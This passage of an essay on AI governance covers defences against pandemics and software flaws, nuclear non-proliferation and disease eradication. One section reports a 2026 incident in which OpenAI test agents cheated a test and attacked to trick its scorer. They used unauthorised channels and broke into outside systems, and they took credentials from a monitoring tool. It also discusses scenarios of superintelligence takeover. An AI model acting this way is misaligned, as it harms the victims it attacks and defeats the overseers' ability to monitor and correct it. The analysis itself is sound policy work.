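| Protective equipment and cleaner air | Reduces transmission, even before anyone has identified the pathogen | Almost none if already in place, but years to install everywhere | That country has more cases, and travellers carry some of them abroad |
| Vaccines | Protect people against a particular pathogen | Months to develop, and longer to distribute | Much the same as for protective equipment |

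Screening is the only one of these defences that follows the weakest-link rule closely, because an attacker can choose the supplier with the weakest screening. Screening rules are also politically fragile. Toner's example comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked.

Developing a vaccine is the slowest stage. The first Covid vaccines took about 11 months to go from a published genome to authorization, which was very fast by historical standards. If cases of a new disease doubled every four days and nothing slowed them, one infection would become about 33 million in 100 days. Detecting the outbreak 12 days sooner would mean an eighth as many cases when the response began, but other measures would still have to hold the disease back until a vaccine was ready.

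Buterin thinks defences could contain an outbreak that nobody prevented. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he guesses that better air quality could reduce the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected could reduce it threefold, and strengthening immune systems could reduce it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity, so the average would fall to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. With a tenfold reduction, the lower end of Buterin's range, the average would be 1.5 and measles would keep spreading.

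These figures also assume that nearly everyone is protected. If the measures covered only half the contacts through which a disease spreads, transmission would fall to ½ + ½ × 1/18, or about 53% of its original level. A case that would otherwise infect three people would then infect about 1.6, so the disease would still spread.

However, a well-protected country doesn't need its neighbours to be equally well protected. Suppose each case there infects *R* other people on average, where *R* is below 1. Each infected traveller then leads to a chain of cases that eventually ends, with an average total of

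1 / (1 − *R*)

including the traveller. That is two cases if *R* is 0.5 and six if it is 0.83. An unprotected country would keep exporting infections and give the pathogen more chances to mutate, but it could not restart the epidemic elsewhere while *R* stayed below 1. If a country's defences only got *R* down to 1.1, a single arrival could be enough to start a large outbreak.

Much of this depends on equipment that is not yet widely used. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months because buildings have good air filters and pocket air testers warn people to put on masks. He admits many of his countermeasures may be unrealistic to deploy soon. He also says his biological arguments don't cover mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms and might escape immune systems altogether.

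### Flaws in software

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

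A stable share of recorded flaws being exploited still implies that the number exploited has risen, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 so far in 2026. But many of the newly recorded flaws already existed, and defenders can't repair a flaw they don't know about.

Repairs are not keeping up with discoveries. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed, or about 4%, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Some of the reports may have been recent, but somebody has to check each one and write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and volunteers maintain a lot of important software. Large companies can do better. Microsoft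 fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

A repair protects only the machines it is installed on, and attackers can use it to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox demonstrated. Phones and browsers often update automatically, so writing the repair is probably the slowest stage for them. For hospital equipment and the computers that control power stations, installing the repair probably takes longer than writing it, because the owners can't easily switch the machines off.

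One country with poor security does less to undermine everyone else than the weakest-link metaphor suggests. Finding and fixing software flaws are closer to best-shot goods, because anyone who uses a program can benefit from a patch, wherever the patch was written. Installing patches mainly protects the owner of the machine. A country that neglects its power grid puts its own electricity at risk, though attackers may also use its computers as a base. The greater danger to all countries is that attackers will find a flaw in widely shared software before anyone has written a patch.

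Buterin expects defenders to win eventually. If everyone has access to an excellent AI for finding flaws, a developer can use it to find and fix them before releasing a program, leaving little for attackers to find. He thinks some flaws will remain, partly because it is hard to specify exactly what people want a program to do, but he expects the most critical systems to become very secure. Before then, an attacker with a better AI than the defenders have could find many flaws. In June, the heads of the Five Eyes security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that AI could make security measures outdated within months rather than years, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*.

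### How long OpenAI's agents went unnoticed

The OpenAI intrusions of 2026 tested these defences against AI agents that nobody had told to attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of difficult hacking problems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the findings of investigators from two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to cheat on the test, and attacked mainly to learn how its automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

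OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Around late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| What the agents reached | When | When OpenAI found out |
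|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Main attack 8 to 13 July | 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked |
| Australian government systems, including a Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August, about two months later |
| Websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Mid-2026 | It didn't notice; researchers at Transluce found the intrusions |

The agents also used more than ten other websites to communicate without permission, though Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) says this did not amount to hacking. Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models hacked real systems during testing.

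Hugging Face's response is good evidence for the defensive approach. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had no authority over OpenAI and did not yet know who was responsible. But the agents had already run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code, so the defence limited the damage but did not prevent it.

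The Australian case went less well. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a public inbox. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), staff read the email the next day, took four more days to alert the country's cyber intelligence agency and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before telling the government, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

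The slowest stage was therefore noticing the intrusion and telling the people affected. A more capable or more hostile system could do far more in two months. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring, but Görgen reports that the company admitted another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it announced new safeguards. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

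Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a conclusion close to Toner's, saying that developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden", as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported. If so, defence still requires restraint, because it works only if the leading developers leave enough time to build it.

### Who pays for defence

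Defences are often public goods themselves. A company that makes its software safer, or a city that detects an outbreak early, protects many people who paid nothing. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that markets therefore produce too little protection and that neither Bostrom nor Buterin had solved this problem. He suggests investigating a tax on AI companies for the dangers they create.

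In a 2025 essay, Buterin suggests that the owner of equipment could be liable if an AI hacked it and used it to cause a disaster. This would give owners of computers and laboratories everywhere a reason to secure them. But the rule would not apply to armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Organizations also have to work together during a crisis. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and include little about a joint response when it fails. He proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance for particular emergencies. Such a plan might have given OpenAI a better point of contact than a public inbox. Each organization still has a reason to let the others spend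 the money, so Mengesha would reward good plans, for example with access to public computing resources, and make organizations forfeit a bond if they failed to act.

### A superintelligence out of control

Most of these defences assume the attacker is no more capable than the defenders. Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover. Bernardi and colleagues discuss loss of control, but mainly as a gradual process in which institutions hand too many decisions to AI. One of their remedies is for governments to remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, which requires that people still have enough control to do so.

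In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 with a dozen engineered pathogens. Buterin objects that the scenario has the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors. The defences wouldn't need to be perfect, because an AI that already had a lot of power might not risk an attack with a good chance of partly failing.

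He says this works only under three conditions. The AI must not control the people or machines that provide physical security in every country. It must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not be able to persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves, which is why he wants individuals to have AI assistants loyal to them.

Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that he would agree with Buterin if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones, but he doubted there would be one. Another commenter pointed out that AI systems would design the defences. If those systems were all on the same side, they could refuse to build whatever would stop them, or build it badly. Even having hundreds of AI companies might not help much, because they would train their systems with similar methods and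 data.

The OpenAI incident offers evidence for both sides, though none of the agents involved was close to superintelligence. Hugging Face used one developer's model to help stop another's. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that other agents had started, so copies of the same model may be poor guards against one another. OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and obtained credentials from its security monitoring tool, a small example of an AI gaining access to the defences meant to catch it.

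The size of the gap between attacker and defender probably matters most. Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants advanced AI to spread enough to maintain a balance of power. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier in December 2026, but if automated research made progress ten times as fast, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Spreading AI more widely to narrow the gap would also give more people the means to misuse it and create more developers who could lose control of a system.

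Other AI systems might well contain an AI that escaped when it was only slightly more capable than they were. There is much less reason to expect them to contain one that was years ahead. In that case, better defences would not easily answer MIRI's claim that a single failure could be final.

Buterin himself doesn't rely entirely on defence. If liability rules weren't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week, and each approval would have to apply to every chip. He considers this a temporary measure, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. But the scheme would have to cover nearly all the world's large data centres, including military ones.

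## How the nuclear regime coped with states outside it

For more than half a century, governments have been trying to control nuclear weapons without every country's consent. The core of their system is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Four countries with nuclear weapons are outside it. None has used these weapons in war, but a network run from one of the four countries sold bomb-making technology to at least three others.

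### The treaty's bargain

The treaty has two classes of member. Countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons. These are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other countries can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. Under the bargain between the two classes:

- Non-nuclear members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their nuclear material.
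- The five nuclear members promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help non-nuclear states make them.
- All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it promise to do so.
- All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

One rule also affects countries that never signed. Members may not supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, unless the material is under safeguards. An outsider that wants to buy from members therefore has to let inspectors in. Similarly, MIRI's draft treaty would let outsiders rent chips only under monitoring.

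The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without needing every country to join, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries had ratified it. France and China stayed out until 1992. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That total includes North Korea, despite its announced withdrawal. Any member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

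South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, hasn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its absence has made no practical difference because it has no weapons programme, and a holdout matters only if it can build a bomb.

### The four armed holdouts

The warhead estimates below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

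| State | Why it is outside | How it got the bomb | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | It would have had to give up the option of a bomb while China, its rival, kept one | Plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied; first test in 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | It would not sign unless India did | Enriched uranium, made with centrifuge designs stolen in the Netherlands; first tests in 1998 | 170 |
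| Israel | It wanted a last resort against hostile neighbours, and neither confirms nor denies that it has one | Plutonium from a reactor at Dimona, built with French help in the late 1950s and early 1960s | 90 |
| North Korea | It joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, citing American threats | Plutonium from its own reactor, and later enriched uranium; first test in 2006 | 60, with material for at least 90 |

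The four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty have about 510 warheads, or 4% of the world's 12,187. The other 96% belong to the five countries that the treaty allows to have them. But warhead counts are only a rough guide to danger, because a small arsenal can be more likely to be used than a large one. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional, but Kristensen and Korda think the risk of sudden escalation between them remains serious.

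Rivalry spread nuclear weapons from one country to the next. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India then refused to give up the option of building its own, and Pakistan, which had lost a war to India in 1971, wanted to match India. A holdout can therefore increase the number of nuclear states by frightening its neighbours, even if it helps no one build a bomb.

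North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal with one day to go, so in January 2003 it claimed that it had already served almost the whole notice period. The IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council a month later, but the treaty's members issued no statement on the withdrawal, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), a background document. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which looks for lessons for AI governance, concludes that a country can leave "with limited consequences". The consequences were limited at first, but the Security Council imposed heavy penalties after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, when it was too late to prevent the country from getting one.

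### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took designs back to Pakistan and bought parts through a network of mostly European suppliers. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Pakistan was also moving to a better type of centrifuge, which left Khan with surplus parts for the old one. He began selling them through many of the channels he had used to buy parts.

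Khan's first major deal was with Iran. In 1987, Iranian officials met members of his network in a Dubai hotel room and paid around $3 million for a set of designs, according to openDemocracy. Iran struggled to build centrifuges from the designs and agreed to buy machines and parts in 1993. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023). Khan's laboratory reportedly had colour brochures and 24-hour technical support (Council on Foreign Relations, *NONPROLIFERATION*).

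Libya was the most ambitious customer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reconstructs its purchases. Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in 1984, but a Libyan official thought it too demanding for the country. Libya bought some information a few years later and felt it had overpaid. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and components for 200 more. In 2000 it ordered 5,000 of a newer model, and later raised the order to 10,000. A plant that size would have needed around a million parts, so the network took over a factory in Malaysia to make many of them. The network also supplied Libya with documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

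American and British intelligence had informers inside the network by then. On 4 October 2003, Italian and American authorities had a German ship, the *BBC China*, unload five containers at the port of Taranto that held thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The seizure gave Washington and London physical evidence to use in talks already under way with Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and he renounced the weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards (Yourish and D'Souza, in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*).

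Khan's network supports the weakest-link objection, because one country outside the treaty, Pakistan, became a source of bomb technology for others. But the network also depended on companies and people in member countries. All three customers were members when they started buying. The IAEA traced the manufacture and shipping of Libya's equipment to companies and individuals in 13 countries, and all of them except Pakistan had signed the treaty. If Malaysia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had controlled their exports better, Khan would have had much less to sell.

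Khan's customers also struggled to use what they bought. Libya tried for about two decades but never enriched any uranium. It ordered 10,000 centrifuges and received many of the parts, but none of the rotating ones, and much of the equipment was barely unpacked. The IAEA found that Libya couldn't have designed or manufactured the components of a weapon even with the documents. Iran got much further, using Khan's designs as the starting point for its own centrifuges. RUSI points out that experts still disagree about how much his help mattered.

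### Bringing the suppliers together

India's 1974 nuclear test showed how easily a country could misuse civilian technology. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy".

The declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976* show American officials facing a weakest-link problem. Exporters that had joined the treaty already had a list of goods they would sell only under safeguards, but France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty. Officials feared that other suppliers might not follow the list either if they thought France would undercut them by selling without conditions. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join a stricter group unless France did.

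The United States therefore brought France in. France didn't want to look like part of a cartel of nuclear "haves", but Kissinger's advisers thought it had reasons to cooperate, because more nuclear powers would reduce its status and more enrichment plants would compete with its own. Kissinger promised that the new group would decide everything by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting in 1975, with France and the Soviet Union among its seven founders.

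The suppliers' group needed consensus, which kept its rules weak. The United States wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. France objected, so the group required safeguards only on what its members sold. An American official who had helped set up the group wrote that its guidelines closed many loopholes but couldn't prevent a country from developing weapons with its own technology. The guidelines were also voluntary, and the group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next.

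The regime had some successes. Under American pressure, France dropped a deal to sell Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium. But Pakistan was already working on enriching uranium, and Khan could buy individual components that weren't on any export control list. The suppliers began meeting again only after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much Iraq had built in secret. In 1992, 18 years after the Indian test, they made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities a condition of sale.

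The condition hurt India's power industry much more than its weapons programme. India tested five more nuclear devices in 1998, but by 2008 its power reactors were running well below capacity because they were short of uranium.

### Inspections, sanctions and seizures

India, Pakistan and Israel each have agreements that let the IAEA inspect particular facilities, usually ones that use foreign equipment or fuel. Inspectors check that nobody diverts material from those sites, but they have no right to visit the reactors and enrichment plants that supply the weapons programmes. The agreements therefore keep suppliers from contributing directly to a bomb but don't limit how many bombs a country makes.

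Changes in American priorities undermined American sanctions on Pakistan. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington wanted Pakistan's help against it. In 1981 Congress allowed aid to resume, and the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion over six years. Pakistan produced enough uranium for its first weapon during that period. President George H. W. Bush stopped the aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Pakistan's 1998 tests brought more sanctions, most of which the United States lifted after the attacks of September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help again. A government watching this could reasonably conclude that it could outlast any punishment.

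After the Khan network was exposed, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every UN member to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private actors, and to control its borders and exports. The resolution binds India, Pakistan and Israel even though they never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan passed an export control law that September, and India passed one the next year. But many countries have been slow to carry out their obligations, and the resolution has no automatic penalties. It also doesn't forbid governments to have nuclear weapons.

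The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003, is less formal. Eleven governments agreed to search suspicious ships and aircraft using powers they already had, and more than 100 countries have since endorsed the initiative. American officials presented the stopping of the *BBC China* as an early success. Other accounts credit intelligence work that had started years before, and the countries involved could have stopped the ship without the initiative. The initiative may still have made later seizures easier, since several countries that register large numbers of merchant ships have agreed to let the United States board those ships quickly.

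North Korea has faced the harshest treatment. The Security Council banned trade in weapons materials in 2006. By the end of 2017 it had also banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited fuel imports. These sanctions made the country poorer and its weapons more expensive, but its arsenal kept growing. The sanctions also depended on China, its main trading partner, and on Russia, which in 2024 vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored violations. In May 2026 the treaty's members couldn't agree to mention North Korea in the draft of their conference's final document.

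North Korea has also spread nuclear technology. It helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 before it was finished, and supplied nuclear material to Libya through Khan. RUSI warns that North Korea could become a supplier like Khan if its leaders needed the money.

### The exception for India

By 2008 the United States had decided that isolating India wasn't working. On 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted an American proposal to let its members sell India nuclear fuel, reactors and technology, although India had not put all its facilities under safeguards. Members could supply only civilian sites that the IAEA inspected.

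In return, the suppliers noted several commitments by India, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) lists. It would:

- separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards, with stronger inspection rights for the IAEA;
- follow the group's export guidelines and not pass enrichment or plutonium-separation technology to countries without it;
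- continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests;
- work towards a treaty to stop producing material for bombs.

India didn't have to join the NPT, limit its arsenal or stop making plutonium for weapons. If it tested again, the suppliers would meet and decide by consensus whether to end cooperation, as a Pacific Forum commentary explained at the time. Any supplier could stop its own sales, but just one friendly to India could block a joint decision.

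The best argument for the waiver is that India was never going to disarm in exchange for reactor fuel. Suppliers could keep demanding that it join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, or settle for some of what they wanted. After Khan, India's promise to control exports was worth having, and India would now lose access to foreign uranium if it broke that promise. India wanted the energy, and its foreign minister welcomed the return to full civil nuclear cooperation (Mukherjee, 2008, *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*).

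The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision to open nuclear trade to India a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had given up the bomb and opened all their facilities to inspection partly to get access to that trade, which India now had while keeping its weapons. Importing uranium for its power stations would also leave India more of its own for weapons. Pakistan wanted the same exception and didn't get it, though China went on selling it reactors.

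India's arsenal has nearly tripled since then, from the 60 to 70 warheads SIPRI estimated in 2008 to 190 today. But Pakistan's grew from about 60 to 170 without a waiver. Pakistan may have been reacting to India, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from the waiver, but it suggests that India would probably have built many of those weapons anyway.

The fear that others would copy India has not come true so far. No member has left the treaty to seek a similar deal, and the suppliers still refuse to admit India or Pakistan to their group because neither has signed the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But India had already stopped testing in 1998 and had no one like Khan spreading its nuclear technology, so some of its promises changed little. The waiver probably made Indian technology less likely to spread, but it caused some resentment among countries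 that had kept the original bargain and did not reduce the danger from the weapons India already had.

### Nine nuclear states, not 25

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted" by how many countries might have the bomb if the effort failed (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

| Year | Kennedy's warning | Actual number |
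|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 at the time | 4 (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France) |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, with China and almost certainly Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, counting India, which had tested one device |
| 2026 | Up to 25 during the 1970s | 9, with Pakistan and North Korea |

South Africa also built six bombs, but it dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Only five more countries have the bomb today than in 1963, although far more could afford one.

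The treaty does not account for the whole difference. Kennedy was describing what might happen without a test ban, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial one that August. Countries such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea had less need for a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. Many others had no obvious enemy. We can't compare the last 60 years with the same period without the treaty, so the size of its contribution is uncertain.

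The nuclear record counts against the strongest version of the weakest-link objection, which predicts that a few holdouts will make everyone else's restraint pointless. There was no rush to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty after India's test in 1974, India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998, or North Korea's in 2006. Most countries went without nuclear weapons because having them would have made them less safe or cost too much, whatever India did.

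The regime is under more strain now. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The UN's head of disarmament affairs, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their commitments if the nuclear powers ignored their own.

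### Copying the treaty for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the treaty and the IAEA one of the clearest precedents for controlling advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes copying the treaty's rule on exports. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be complying with its safeguards.

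Such a rule has a reasonable chance of working where the nuclear one did. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make, and few countries can supply them. France's example suggests that the suppliers don't all have to sign a treaty first, as long as each has its own reasons to cooperate, but that they would have to accept weak rules at first.

However, chips aren't radioactive, so a hidden stock would be harder for inspectors to detect. Hatz also notes that nothing in the nuclear world is much like releasing a model's trained weights. The nearest thing is probably the documents that Khan's network passed around, many of which were electronic files. The IAEA found this disturbing because the files were so easy to copy. But Libya had weapon designs and still couldn't make a weapon, since it lacked the material and the engineers. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model has a finished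 product and needs only enough chips to run it.

Nuclear programmes were also slow. Pakistan needed about a decade to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and Libya failed after two decades. That gave intelligence agencies time to place informers in Khan's network and suppliers time to fix their rules, even though they made only one major fix every 18 years. By contrast, an open-weight model had advanced hacking ability about five months after Anthropic's restricted model did. A suppliers' group for AI that worked at the pace of the nuclear one would always be controlling obsolete technology.

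Governments also knew when a country had tested a nuclear device, because the explosion shakes the ground. India's test embarrassed Canada and the United States into acting within months. Training a dangerous model produces no such signal. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face was public and alarming, but it led to better monitoring at one company, not to an international agreement. As Hatz observes, there is also no consensus about the dangers of AI comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

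The likely holdouts from a halt on superintelligence are also more powerful than the nuclear holdouts were. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were all weaker than the countries trying to restrain them. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed that fewer countries should have the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty suited them both because it let them keep their own weapons. A halt on superintelligence would have to bind the United States and China, which are furthest ahead. Resolution 1540 and the sanctions on North Korea both came from the Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any action against itself.

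A treaty that copied the NPT more closely would let the leading countries keep developing advanced AI and restrict everyone else. Hatz describes one such proposal, "NPT+", which would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, with rules on its use and a share of the benefits for the rest. This might reduce misuse by limiting who has powerful models. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, which is most likely to begin in the countries allowed to keep developing them.

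### What possession means

The world has been able to live with four nuclear-armed states outside the regime mainly because a nuclear weapon can sit in a bunker for decades without harming anyone. For a catastrophe to happen, a state that has built a weapon must also use it or lose it to somebody who will, and deterrence, diplomacy or luck can prevent that.

Even so, their record of non-use is too short to show that the risk is low. Counting from about 1967 for Israel, 1998 for India and Pakistan, and 2006 for North Korea, the four have had usable weapons for a combined 135 years. Suppose each had a 1% chance of using one in any given year. The probability of no use in 135 years would be about 26% (0.99¹³⁵), so their record would not be very surprising. If the same risk continued for another 50 years, the chance that at least one of the four used a weapon would be about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).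 The true risk may be far lower than 1% a year.

AI systems that help people make weapons or attack power grids are fairly similar to nuclear weapons. A government can have one without using it, and threats can deter its use, though private users of an open-weight model are harder to deter. By contrast, a superintelligence that its makers can't control could do harm without anyone deciding to use it. If MIRI is right that present methods would probably produce such a system, then the dangerous act is building it, and an AI regime with the nuclear regime's record would already have failed to prevent that four times.

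## How other regimes dealt with lax jurisdictions

The nuclear holdouts wanted the bomb enough to endure sanctions. Many lax jurisdictions have weaker motives. A government may lack the money or staff to enforce a rule, or may profit from not enforcing it. Campaigns against disease, money laundering and damage to the ozone layer had to win the cooperation of such governments without a world authority, and relied mainly on aid, trade and access to banks.

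### Smallpox and polio

Eradicating a disease is close to a pure weakest-link problem, because one country where a virus still circulates can reinfect the rest. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was endemic in 31 countries and infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. WHO couldn't order any government to act. It offered vaccine, much of it from the Soviet Union and the United States, along with money and foreign staff. The campaign cost about $300 million, and international donors paid roughly a third.

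Smallpox causes an unmistakable rash, so teams could search for cases, isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them instead of vaccinating everyone. In India, health workers went house to house and sometimes vaccinated people by force. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, after officials there had at first concealed an outbreak.

The last person to die of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in Britain, who caught it in 1978 while a laboratory on the floor below was growing the virus. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably reached her through a service duct. Experts disputed this when the university was tried for safety violations, and the court acquitted it. An outbreak in 1966 had also begun with a photographer at the same medical school. By 1978 even the poorest countries had eliminated the disease,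 and the remaining source of infection was a research laboratory in a rich country. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are now known to keep the virus.

Polio has been much harder to eradicate. It paralysed an estimated 350,000 people in 1988, when the global campaign began. The wild virus is now endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan, but cases there have twice fallen close to zero and risen again. The table's figures up to 2024 come from WHO (2025), and those for 2025 come from Herriman's *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (2026). The latest total for both countries is from Rahmati's *Afghanistan and Pakistan Record 60 Polio Cases in 2026* (2026), and the latest count for Pakistan alone is from Herriman's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026).

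| Year | Pakistan | Afghanistan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| 2019 | 147 | 29 | 176 |
| 2020 | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| 2021 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2022 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2024 | 74 | 25 | 99 |
| 2025 | 31 | 21 | 52 |
| 2026 | 11 by 1 December | 42 by 23 October | 60 by early December |

Part of the difficulty is that only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so health workers can't find the virus by looking for patients. Pakistan had one case in 2021, but 65 environmental samples, such as sewage, tested positive that year, according to WHO.

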